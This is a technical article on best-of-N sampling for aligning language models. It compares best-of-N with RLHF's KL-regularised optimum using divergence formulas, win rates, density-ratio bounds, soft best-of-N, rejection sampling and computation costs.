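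Gui and colleagues knew of the correction but considered it negligible in practice, because a prompt has a vast number of possible responses, each improbable. That is a fair description of prompts for essays and summaries, but not of prompts with one obvious short answer, and evaluation sets often contain both kinds. If a quarter of the prompts behaved like the two-response example and the rest like the continuous case, the average divergence of best-of-64 would be 2.55 nats, compared with 3.17 from the formula (own calculation).

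### Estimating the divergence

Calculating the exact divergence would require the rank and probability of every possible response. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only ε, the reference probability of the response that best-of-N returned, which anyone running the model can compute:

d(ε) = (1−ε)^N · [log N + (N−1) · log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N] + [1 − (1−ε)^N] · log{[1 − (1−ε)^N]/ε}

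The estimator treats the returned response as the top-scoring one, so that response occupies the interval from 1−ε to 1. The second term is the exact contribution of that interval, while the first treats rewards below it as continuous. The estimator never exceeds the usual formula and approaches it as ε approaches zero. In the two-response example at N = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.46 and 0.64 from the usual formula (own calculation).

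If ε is the probability of the top-scoring response, d(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. But a user sees only the response selected this time, which may not be the best the model can produce. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that if ε is instead the probability of the selected response, the average of d(ε) over best-of-N's responses is still an upper bound. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. Beirami and colleagues did prove that a simpler estimator, log{[1 − (1−ε)^N]/ε}, is an upper bound on average, but it is too high by (N−1)/N nats when every response is improbable, which is almost one nat at N = 64.

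A single estimate can also be far from the average. In an example where the three best responses had probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the estimate depended heavily on which of them appeared. Averaging over repeated runs of best-of-N reduces this noise.

They then tested the estimator on Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B model, using four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Two of the prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", led to predictable, low-entropy responses. For these, the usual formula was loose even at N of about 20, while the estimator stayed very close to the proven bound, which they calculated by estimating the top response's probability from 100 samples. One of the other two prompts asked for three tips for staying healthy, which has many possible answers.

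This shows that the gap occurs in a real model, but gives little idea of how common it is. Beirami and colleagues chose the prompts by hand and call them cherry-picked. They also used rewards that encouraged a large gap. One was the response's log-probability under the model, so best-of-N selected the most likely of the N responses. The other favoured short responses, which tend to be more likely than long ones.

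### What the correction changes in published comparisons

If researchers plot measured rewards or win rates against KL divergence but take best-of-N's divergence from the formula, they place its points too far to the right and understate how well it performs at a given divergence. Beirami and colleagues list several papers with such plots, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the best-known comparison of best-of-N with reinforcement learning.

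Correcting this error would not overturn a finding that best-of-N beats a trained policy at the same KL divergence, and might strengthen it. The correction could overturn a finding that the trained policy wins by a small margin, particularly if the prompts have short answers or the reward model gives many ties. It should be very small for long responses with finely graded scores.

Measuring the win rate is essential here because the formula N/(N+1) overstates it. In the two-response example, best-of-16 has a win rate of 75% at 0.69 nats. Pairing the measured win rate with the KL formula overstates the divergence, giving 1.84 nats. A curve drawn from the two formulas understates it, reaching 75% at only 0.43 nats, the value for N = 3 (own calculations). Beirami and colleagues conjecture that best-of-N on a discrete model never has a higher win rate than this theoretical curve at the same divergence.

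### No response becomes more than N times as likely

Best-of-N can return a response only if at least one of its N draws produced it. The probability of that is at most N times the response's reference probability, so the density ratio never exceeds N. In the continuous case the bound is visible in the expression N · u^(N−1), since u is at most 1. For discrete responses, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, write the ratio as

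π_N(y)/π₀(y) = Σ F(y)^(N−1−k) · F⁻(y)^k, for k from 0 to N−1

There are N terms, each at most 1. Both F and F⁻ are proportions, so Schweisthal and colleagues can estimate the ratio by counting how many reference samples score below a response or tie with it. This works even for a commercial model whose provider does not reveal probabilities, where the estimator d(ε) would be unusable.

The same argument applies to any set of responses and any reward. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses, best-of-64 gives it at most 64 times in 10,000, even if the reward model ranks dangerous advice above everything else.

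A KL limit gives no such guarantee, because it constrains only the average of the log ratio. The class of strange responses from earlier has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000. Best-of-4 produces the class at most 0.4% of the time, and its divergence is at most 0.64 nats. Another policy with a divergence of 0.64 nats could produce the class 15% of the time, about 150 times as often as the reference does. The difference is greater for rarer responses. A policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion response to 1% with a divergence of only 0.15 nats (own calculations).

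The exponential tilt can do this too if a rare response scores highly enough. Suppose that rewards are normal under the reference policy, and choose β so that the tilt has the same KL divergence as best-of-64, 3.17 nats. The tilt then makes a response 5 standard deviations above the mean about 12,000 times as likely, whereas best-of-64 makes it at most 64 times as likely (own calculation). If the reward model gave that score by mistake, the tilt amplifies the mistake far more than best-of-64 does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the reference policy. KL regularisation does not prevent this.

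Mroueh's bound on the Rényi divergence connects the two kinds of limit. This divergence has a parameter α that sets how much weight the largest density ratios receive. It equals the KL divergence when α is 1 and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows. For best-of-N, the bound rises from log N − (N−1)/N to log N as α increases from 1, a difference of less than 1 nat. When rewards are continuous, the average log ratio under best-of-N is therefore close to the maximum, and few of the responses it returns have had their probability raised much more than the others.

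Selecting several times within a response raises the cap on the density ratio. Beirami and colleagues analyse a variant that builds a response in blocks, drawing N continuations for each block and keeping the best. Its KL divergence is at most the usual formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. With five blocks and N = 4, this limit is 3.18 nats, almost the same as for ordinary best-of-64. But selection at each block can multiply a response's probability by up to 4, so the cap is 4⁵, or 1,024, compared with 64 for best-of-64 (own calculations).

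The cap also applies to good responses. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-64 solves it at most 64 times in a million, however accurate the reward model is.

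## How close does best-of-N come to the optimum?

Best-of-N and the exponential tilt both work by reweighting the reference policy. The tilt multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from a constant, and best-of-N multiplies it by N · u^(N−1), where u is the reward quantile. A power can be rewritten as an exponential:

u^(N−1) = exp[(N−1) · log u]

Best-of-N is therefore also an exponential tilt, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(N−1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this identity in *BOND* to connect the two methods. When rewards are continuous, no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average log quantile than best-of-N. A perfect RLHF run with log u as its reward and β = 1/15 would produce exactly the best-of-16 distribution.

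For discrete responses, the reward needs a correction. With F as the share of reference responses that score no higher and F⁻ as the share that score strictly lower, best-of-N is the exact optimum for the reward

log F + [1/(N−1)] · log[1 + F⁻/F + (F⁻/F)² + … + (F⁻/F)^(N−1)]

The second term lies between 0 and log N/(N−1), so it matters less as N grows. The implicit rewards for best-of-4 in the "Why is the sky blue?" example are as follows (own calculations).

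| Response | Proxy reward | Reward that best-of-4 implicitly maximises |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.92 |
| B | 1 | −0.11 |
| C | 2 | 0.24 |
| D | 3 | 0.41 |

The proxy reward rises by 1 at each step, but the implicit reward rises by 0.80, then 0.36, then 0.17. Log quantiles behave this way in general. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is better described as avoiding bad responses than as seeking excellent ones.

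Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) state in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that best-of-N is not the optimum of the ordinary KL-regularised objective. The two coincide only at the extremes. At N = 1, best-of-N is the reference policy, which the optimum approaches as β grows without limit. As N grows, best-of-N approaches always giving the top-scoring response, as the optimum does when β approaches zero. In between, they transform the reward differently, so how far best-of-N falls short depends on what we want to maximise.

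In the sky example, best-of-4 raises the average proxy reward by 1.08, which is 95% of the 1.13 gain from the best policy at the same divergence. The policy partway through RLHF achieves 94% of the largest gain possible at its own, smaller divergence (own calculations).

### When the goal is win rate

Because a policy's win rate is its average quantile, the policy with the highest win rate at each KL divergence is the exponential tilt with u itself as the reward, as Gui and colleagues show. Writing c for 1/β, its density ratio is proportional to exp(cu), and integrating over u from 0 to 1 gives

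win rate = [(c−1)e^c + 1] / [c(e^c − 1)]

KL = [(c−1)e^c + 1] / (e^c − 1) − log[(e^c − 1)/c]

By the second formula, this policy has the same KL divergence as best-of-2 (log 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats) when c is about 2.29. The first formula then gives a win rate of 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. Gui and colleagues find that this gap, under one percentage point, is the largest for any N.

The table below adds rewind-and-repeat, a selection method that draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share w of reference responses reaches the threshold, this method has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. Each row compares the three policies at the same divergence (own calculations from the formulas).

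| N | KL (nats) | Rewind-and-repeat | Best-of-N | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 58.8% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 73.5% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 92.0% | 94.12% | 94.13% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Rewind-and-repeat does clearly worse because it treats a response just above the threshold the same as the best possible response. So not every way of selecting high-scoring samples is close to optimal.

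Best-of-N comes so close to the optimum because log u is very close to u − 1 when the quantile u is near 1. When N is large, nearly all the responses it returns have quantiles in that range, so maximising the log quantile is almost the same as maximising the quantile. The gap in win rate is then roughly 1/(2N³) (own calculation).

The theorem assumes continuous rewards, but Beirami and colleagues show that this matters little when every response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, best-of-N's win rate is at most (N−1)δ/2 below N/(N+1). They also test a model with only three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best, and find the two trade-off curves very close. At N = 4, best-of-N wins 71.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the best policy at the same divergence. Best-of-4 gives both the worst and the best response less often than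 the optimal policy does, at 0.8% compared with 4% for the worst and 34% compared with 41% for the best (own calculations).

### When the goal is average reward

A win rate counts narrow and large wins equally. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have a meaningful scale, such as the number of tests a program passes. Average reward reflects the size of each improvement, but the result then depends on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy.

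The table shows best-of-N's gain in average reward as a share of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence (own calculations).

| Rewards under the reference policy | N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, with ties broken at random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A maximum minus an exponential variable | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Normal | 91% | 92% | 94% |
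| Exponential | 66% | 72% | 80% |

With two reward values, such as pass and fail, best-of-N with random tie-breaking and the exponential tilt both change only the balance between the two groups of responses. If half of the reference responses pass, best-of-4 raises the odds of passing from 1 to 15, as does the tilt when exp(1/β) is 15. Breaking ties by another rule, such as choosing the shortest answer, would add KL divergence without adding reward.

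The second row follows from the log-quantile identity. If rewards fall short of a maximum by an exponentially distributed amount, the reward is a constant plus a multiple of log u, so best-of-N is exactly optimal. Uniform rewards are rescaled quantiles, so the third row repeats the win-rate result.

For normally distributed rewards, the highest possible gain at a given KL divergence is σ · √(2 KL). Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.835 nats, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Its actual gain averages 1.77 standard deviations, the expected maximum of 16 normal draws. The optimal policy could reach the same gain with 1.56 nats, 0.28 fewer than best-of-16.

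The gap is larger for exponential rewards, which have a longer upper tail. If the mean reward is 1, the highest of 16 draws averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16, or 3.38, a gain of 2.38. Tilting an exponential distribution gives another exponential with a higher mean. If the new mean is 1 + g, the KL divergence is g − log(1 + g), and setting this to 1.835 gives a gain of 3.29.

The difference comes from the highest-scoring responses. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, but in the exponential case the tilt makes a response at the 99.9th percentile of scores 47 times as likely (own calculation). Best-of-N therefore captures only part of the extra gain that thicker tails make possible.

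A few responses with unequal rewards can produce a similar gap. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-N stays visibly below the frontier until N is about 50. At N = 4, it gains 0.153 in average reward, compared with 0.232 for the best policy at the same divergence. Best-of-4 raises the probability of the middle response from 20% to 50%, because it beats the worst response, which makes up 75% of samples. But its reward is only slightly higher than the worst response's. The optimal policy leaves the middle response at 19% and raises the best one to 34%, compared with 19% under best-of-4 (own calculations).

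The ranking reverses if we judge the same policies by win rate. With normal rewards and a divergence of 1.835 nats, the tilt that maximises average reward wins 91.2% of comparisons with the reference, and best-of-16 wins 94.1% (own calculation). Each policy does better on the measure for which it is optimal or nearly optimal, so neither result shows that one method is closer to the optimum in general.

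### Long responses

Yang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified language model, best-of-N becomes equivalent to the optimal policy as responses get longer. The model draws each of a response's m tokens independently from the same distribution p, and the reward is the sum of per-token rewards. They limit the KL divergence to δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and set N = exp(mδ).

Because the reward is a sum, exp(r/β) is a product over tokens. The optimal policy therefore also draws its tokens independently, from a tilted distribution φ.

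The reference model produces a response with token frequencies t with probability roughly exp[−m · KL(t ‖ p)]. With exp(mδ) draws, the samples will almost certainly include all frequencies whose divergence from p is below δ, and almost certainly none whose divergence is well above it. Best-of-N returns the sample with the highest reward, which amounts to maximising reward subject to a KL limit of δ. The solution to that problem is φ, so the token frequencies of best-of-N's responses also converge to φ, and its average reward per token converges to the optimal value.

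Yang and colleagues then apply their lemma that near-optimal policies must resemble the tilt. Writing π_N for best-of-N and π_Δ for the optimal policy with Δ = mδ, the result is

(1/m) · KL(π_N ‖ π_Δ) → 0 as m grows

One limit of the theorem is that N grows exponentially with response length. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response requires about 150 samples, which is feasible. At 0.1 nats per token, it requires about 5 · 10²¹ (own calculations).

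The theorem also shows only that the divergence per token vanishes, which could be true even if the total divergence grew with the square root of the length. It therefore does not establish that the divergence itself is vanishingly small, as Yang and colleagues' introduction describes it. The policies do differ in structure, because tokens are no longer independent under best-of-N. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, with two-token responses and N = 2, the highest-reward token appears in each position 33% of the time. If the tokens were independent, it would appear in both positions 11% of the time, but it does so only 8% of the time.

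When N is fixed, the per-token result does not guarantee that best-of-N gets close to the optimal reward. A sum of many independent token rewards is approximately normal, so best-of-16 achieves about 92% of the possible gain, however long the responses are. Its divergence from the optimal policy levels off at about 0.29 nats, so the divergence per token approaches zero as responses get longer, but the relative shortfall in reward does not (own calculations).

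Yang and colleagues also report small numerical tests. With three possible tokens, ten-token responses and N of about 3, the average token frequencies under best-of-N were very close to φ. In other tests, they drew p and a second distribution q at random over K outcomes and used log q as the reward. For K above 1,000, best-of-N's divergence from the optimal policy was at most 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. For K below 10, it stayed under 0.5 nats.

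The 0.01 figure depends on how one draws q. If we draw K independent numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and divide them by their sum to get q, the rewards are logarithms of uniform variables plus a constant. For large K, this is the log-quantile reward, for which best-of-N is exactly optimal. If we instead draw q uniformly from the set of all distributions, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at N = 16, even with unlimited K (own calculations). The test may therefore have used a favourable case, and it provides little evidence about the rewards of real reward models.

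Mroueh offers a bound for finite N that requires neither independent tokens nor additive rewards. If rewards lie between −M and M, N = exp(Δ), and β is the value for which the tilt has a KL divergence of Δ, then

KL(π_N ‖ π_Δ) ≤ √(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) · e^(−Δ/2)

The last factor shrinks as N grows, but reaching a larger Δ requires a smaller β, which makes the exponential in the brackets grow. For rewards in this range, M/β must be at least √(2Δ). Even at this minimum, the bound stays above 1 nat for every N from 2 to at least 10¹⁸ (own calculation), so it gives no useful guarantee for any N used in practice.

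### One N for many prompts

So far, the comparison has been for a single prompt. Across many prompts with long responses, using the same N for every prompt results in almost the same divergence on each, whereas using the same β results in more divergence on prompts where rewards vary more.

In the earlier example of two prompts with standard deviations of 1 and 3, giving both the same divergence achieved 89% of the largest average gain. For normal rewards, this fraction is the mean of the standard deviations divided by their root mean square, here 2/√5. The loss is zero when all prompts have the same standard deviation and grows as the standard deviations become more unequal.

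This loss comes on top of best-of-N's shortfall on each prompt. Best-of-16 gains 1.77 on one prompt and 5.30 on the other, for an average of 3.53. The best policy with the same average divergence gains 4.28 on average. Best-of-16 therefore achieves 82% of the possible gain, because this loss leaves 89% and the shortfall on each prompt leaves 92% of that (own calculations).

Using a different N for each prompt can recover most of the allocation loss. With N = 3 on the prompt with less variable rewards and N = 64 on the other, the average divergence is almost unchanged at 1.80 nats, and the gain is 93% of the maximum. However, the average number of samples rises from 16 to 33.5, and the developer has to estimate how much rewards vary on each prompt before choosing N (own calculations).

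For pass/fail rewards, best-of-N is on the frontier for each prompt but can fall below the frontier for the average across prompts. Suppose the reference policy passes 10% of the time on one prompt and 90% on another. Best-of-4 raises these rates to 34% and 99.99%, with divergences of 0.22 and 0.10 nats. At those points, reward rises at a rate of 0.64 per nat on the harder prompt but only 0.14 on the easier one. A single β would put more of the divergence into the harder prompt, giving pass rates of about 38% and 98%. Best-of-4 still achieves 96% of the possible gain in this example (own calculations).

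Using a single N for every prompt causes no allocation loss if the goal is win rate. Reward quantiles have the same uniform distribution on every prompt, whatever the spread of the rewards, so the policy that Gui and colleagues derive has the same c, win rate and divergence on every prompt.

### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N falls short on average reward because it uses only the order of the candidates' scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes a version that uses their size. It draws N responses from the reference policy as usual, but then chooses one at random, selecting candidate i with probability

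exp(r_i/λ) / [exp(r₁/λ) + … + exp(r_N/λ)]

The temperature λ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. With a very large λ, it picks a candidate almost uniformly, which gives the reference policy. As N grows with λ fixed, the distribution of its responses converges to the exponential tilt with β = λ.

To bound the remaining distance, write Z for the reference average of exp(r/λ). A response y competes against N − 1 other draws, whose weights add up to (N−1)Z on average. Because the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, the probability that soft best-of-N returns y is at least

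π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / [exp(r(y)/λ)/N + (N−1)Z/N]

The tilt gives y the probability π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)/Z. Dividing this by the expression above, taking the logarithm and averaging over the tilt's responses gives

KL(tilt ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + V/N)

where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the reference policy divided by Z². The bound therefore falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large. This divergence averages over the tilt's responses, whereas the results of Yang and colleagues and Mroueh average over best-of-N's.

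For rewards between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(1/(2λ)). To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats, N must be about 14 when λ is 0.5, about 370 when λ is 0.2, and about 55,000 when λ is 0.1 (own calculations). The guarantee becomes useless as λ approaches zero, where the method turns into ordinary best-of-N.

The paper also claims that the 1/N rate is the best possible, but a direct calculation suggests otherwise. If two equally likely responses have rewards of 0 and 1, and exp(1/λ) = 3, the tilt gives the better response 75% of the time (own calculations).

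| N | Probability of the better response | KL from the tilt to soft best-of-N (nats) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 0.0354 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 69.4% | 0.0077 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 72.4% | 0.0017 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 73.8% | 0.0004 | 0.016 |

Each doubling of N roughly halves the error in the probability and cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The divergence therefore falls as 1/N², as expected, because KL divergence is proportional to the square of small changes in probability. The upper bound holds, but soft best-of-N converges faster than the paper claims, at least in this example.

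The paper proves a similar result for reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward of soft best-of-N falls short of the tilt's by at most a fraction M/(M+N), where M is exp(1/λ)/Z − 1. In the three-response example, the tilt with the same KL divergence as best-of-4 has a λ of 0.336 and an average reward of 0.318. The proof also allows replacing exp(1/λ) with the weight of the best available response, which guarantees that soft best-of-64 with this λ averages at least 0.292. Best-of-4 averages 0.239 (own calculations). Getting closer to the frontier thus takes many more samples than four.

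The number of samples needed can also grow exponentially with response length. With independent tokens and additive rewards, 1 + V for the whole response is the product of the 1 + V values for the individual tokens. If each token contributes a factor of only 1.1, a 100-token response has a V of about 13,800, and the guarantee of 0.1 nats requires about 130,000 samples (own calculation). Selecting among candidates for each token separately avoids this growth but requires a reward model that can score every token as the model writes it.

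## How much computation does each method need?

Best-of-N costs N samples per answer, so inverting the formula KL = log N − (N−1)/N gives the cost of a given movement. When N is large, the last term is almost 1, so

N ≈ exp(KL + 1)

| KL (nats) | N for best-of-N | Fewest draws possible, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 19 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 400 | 148 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 22,000 |

In best-of-N selection, each extra nat of KL divergence multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. The formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, so a model with short or repetitive answers may need more samples than the formula implies. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes nearly 3,000 samples (own calculations).

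### Can a better sampler avoid the cost?

The last column of the table applies to any method that draws responses from the reference policy and returns one of them, even if it decides when to stop while drawing. The argument that best-of-N's density ratio is at most N also holds here, with the average number of draws in place of N. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed the logarithm of that average. Reaching a divergence of Δ nats takes at least exp(Δ) draws on average, and best-of-N uses at most about 2.7 times as many (own derivation). Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove the same density-ratio bound for a fixed number of draws in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*.

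Rejection sampling, a method that they trace to John von Neumann in 1951, can produce exact samples from the exponential tilt. It draws a response y from the reference policy and accepts it with probability

exp[(r(y) − r_max)/β]

where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the response, it draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting y is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so the accepted responses follow the tilt. The normalising constant Z is not needed, but r_max is. The average number of draws equals the tilt's largest density ratio, exp(r_max/β)/Z.

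In the "Why is the sky blue?" example with β at 0.5, the rejection sampler always accepts D, and accepts C, B and A with probabilities of 14%, 2% and 0.2%. It takes 7.5 draws on average and has an average reward of 2.69. Best-of-8 takes slightly more draws and averages 2.51, but it stays closer to the original model, at 1.12 nats compared with 1.40 for rejection sampling (own calculations).

The example needs few draws because the reference policy already gives the best answer 10% of the time. If the top responses are rare, the average number of draws per answer can approach exp(R_max/β) for rewards between 0 and R_max, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. With R_max at 10 and β at 1, that is about 22,000 draws. With normally distributed rewards, the density ratio has no maximum, so no finite average number of draws gives an exact sample.

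An approximate sample may be good enough. Block and Polyanskiy study how many draws a selection method needs to come within ε of a target policy, meaning that the probabilities the two assign to any set of responses differ by at most ε. If we know only the target's KL divergence from the reference, about exp(KL/ε) draws are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that some targets do require about this many draws.

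In an example of their construction, a target policy gives a certain class of answers 20% of the time, and the reference policy gives that class 9 times in a million. The KL divergence is only 1.8 nats. But with fewer than about 11,000 draws, a sampler will find an answer of that class less than 10% of the time, so it must fall more than 10 percentage points short of the target's 20% (own calculation). Best-of-19 has a slightly larger KL divergence from the reference policy but needs only 19 draws, because it spreads the change in probability over many responses instead of concentrating it on a rare class.

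The tilt (the optimal policy) is usually a much easier target. With normal rewards and a divergence of 2 nats, coming within 0.1 of it requires at least 45 draws. Best-of-27 matches the tilt's average reward, at a slightly higher divergence of 2.33 nats (own calculations). Matching the tilt's average reward can therefore take fewer samples than approximating its distribution.

Selecting among samples from the reference policy can require many samples even when the reward model is perfect. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, construct problems in which the proxy reward equals the true reward and a good comparison policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. On these problems, any method that selects among reference samples needs about M of them, up to logarithmic factors, to come close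 to the comparison policy's win rate.

Importance sampling has a related limit. It estimates an average under a new policy, such as the expected reward, by weighting reference samples by their density ratios. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient when the log density ratio stays close to its average. If the log ratio typically fluctuates by s, exp(KL + s) samples are enough and exp(KL − s) are too few, up to a constant multiple of s in the exponent. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the original abstract mentions only the exp(KL) threshold, while the theorems are more precise.

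The fluctuations matter at the divergences common in alignment. For normal rewards, their standard deviation is √(2 KL). At a divergence of 2 nats, this is also 2 nats, so the rule's estimate of 7 samples could be off by a factor of 7 either way (own calculation). The rule describes how fast the required number of samples grows with the divergence, but it isn't precise enough to choose N.

### Stopping at a score threshold

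Best-of-N always makes N draws, even if the first one is excellent. Rewind-and-repeat stops at the first response that reaches a score threshold. If one in M responses from the reference model reaches the threshold, the method takes M draws on average. The first row of the table uses the win-rate and KL formulas from the previous section.

| | Average draws | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
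| Threshold at the top 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| Best-of-26 | 26 | 2.30 | 96.3% |

The threshold method wins more often than best-of-N with the same number of samples, but less often at the same KL divergence. To reach a 95% win rate, best-of-N needs 19 samples, almost twice as many as the threshold method, but its KL divergence is 0.3 nats lower (own calculations).

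No method that selects among reference samples can beat the threshold method's win rate for the same average number of draws. A method that averages M draws can make a response at most M times as likely as it is under the reference model. Under that limit, the win rate is highest when only the top 1/M of responses remain, each M times as likely as before. This is the threshold policy (own derivation, for continuous rewards). So a developer should prefer a threshold when computation is limited and best-of-N when the priority is limiting KL divergence.

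The comparison assumes that the developer knows which score marks the top 10% for each prompt. Using one fixed score for all prompts can take many more draws. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of responses to one prompt reach the threshold. If the mean reward on another prompt is lower by 2, reaching the same threshold takes about 1,900 draws on average. Even when the threshold marks exactly the top 10% for each prompt, the number of draws varies, and about one query in 100 needs more than 44 (own calculations).

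Sriraman and Block's method does not need a known threshold. It draws a fixed number of responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M. They designed it to guard against errors in the reward model, and it does not save computation. With 100 draws and M = 10, they guarantee a win rate of at least 94%, which best-of-N reaches with 16 draws.

### Scoring unfinished responses

The limits above apply to methods that choose among complete responses. A method that scores responses while the model is still writing them can do better.

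Blockwise best-of-N selects among N continuations for each block of text. It generates about as many tokens as N ordinary responses, regardless of the number of blocks, but its KL divergence can grow with each block. With ten blocks, reaching 10 nats takes about 6 continuations per block, whereas ordinary best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples (own calculation).

Suppose a response has five blocks, and its reward is the sum of five independent, normally distributed block rewards with equal variance. Choosing the best of 4 for each block raises the expected reward by 2.30 standard deviations of the total reward, at a KL divergence of 3.18 nats. Best-of-64 on whole responses raises it by 2.34 at 3.17 nats, so the blockwise method gets almost the same result using a sixteenth of the tokens (own calculations). This saving is idealised but plausible, since Beirami and colleagues report that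 blockwise selection generally reaches similar reward–KL trade-offs with an N ten times smaller.

The method depends on predicting the value of an unfinished response. It may be hard to tell from an opening paragraph whether the argument will hold up, and reward models trained on complete answers may score it inaccurately. In the five-block example, if the block scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true block rewards, the gain would halve to 1.15 standard deviations, but the KL divergence would stay at 3.18 nats (own calculation). Beirami and colleagues credit Mudgal and colleagues with extending best-of-N to blocks using Q-learning, a reinforcement learning technique for estimating future reward.

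Speculative rejection, credited to Sun and colleagues, uses partial scores more conservatively. It starts many responses, scores them partway through, drops those that look unpromising and finishes the rest. Each surviving response is still an ordinary sample from the reference policy, so the method saves tokens without combining the best parts of different responses.

Suppose best-of-N selection starts 64 responses and discards the lower-scoring half of those remaining at one quarter, one half and three quarters of their length. It then generates as many tokens as 30 full responses, 53% fewer than completing all 64. Keeping only 8 after the first tenth would reduce this to 13.6 full responses, 79% fewer. Either approach may discard the response that would have scored highest. If partial and final scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the first halving discards that response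 roughly one time in ten. With a correlation of 0.8, this happens less than 1% of the time (own calculations).

### Paying once for training

RLHF has a large initial cost, but the trained model then needs only one sample per query. Let C be the cost of training, measured in ordinary samples from the model. After Q queries, RLHF has cost C + Q samples and best-of-N has cost N · Q. The two are equal when

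Q = C/(N − 1)

For example, if training uses 400,000 responses, and generating, scoring and updating the model on each one takes as much computation as five ordinary samples, then C is 2 million. RLHF then uses less total computation than best-of-4 after about 667,000 queries, best-of-16 after about 133,000, and best-of-64 after about 32,000 (own calculations).

A popular chatbot would quickly pass any of these figures. For a researcher testing a new reward model on 1,000 prompts, best-of-16 would take less computation, since it would need 16,000 samples and training would take as much computation as generating 2 million. The count restarts whenever the developer changes the reward model and retrains.

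The formula leaves out the computation that best-of-N uses to score each sample. If scoring a response takes as much computation as generating it, each query takes as much as generating 2N responses, and the break-even point against best-of-16 falls to about 65,000 queries (own calculation). The computation used to build the reward model does not affect the comparison, because both methods need one.

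With enough hardware, the 16 samples in best-of-16 can run in parallel, so it need not take 16 times as long as generating one response. But the user has to wait for all 16 responses to be generated and scored, whereas a model trained with RLHF can display its answer as it writes.

The calculation also assumes that the two policies are equally good, which they were not in *WebGPT*. The N in the formula should therefore be the one at which best-of-N matches the trained policy's quality. If RLHF produced a policy only as good as best-of-4, it would take 667,000 queries to make up for the computation used in training, even if the developer could run best-of-16. More efficient samplers also raise the break-even point. When blockwise selection with N = 4 matches best-of-64, the break-even point is 667,000 queries instead of 32,000.

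Developers can also train the model to imitate its own best-of-N answers, which similarly replaces a cost per query with a single initial cost.

### Training also has to find good responses

RLHF can reinforce only what the model generates during training. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, the model needs a million attempts on average to produce it once. Training therefore depends on coverage, the probability that the reference policy gives to the responses of a better policy.

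Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study this cost for a simple class of policies, in which the log density ratio is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, apart from a normalising constant. They count reward queries, which measure how much feedback an algorithm needs, separately from samples drawn from the model, which stand in for computation. They measure coverage by the largest density ratio between the optimal KL-regularised policy and the reference, so a large ratio means poor coverage. For any algorithm in their framework, the number of samples must be at least on the order of

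min{largest density ratio, exp(R_max/β)}

This is a worst-case result. It applies even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class, as well as from the reference policy.

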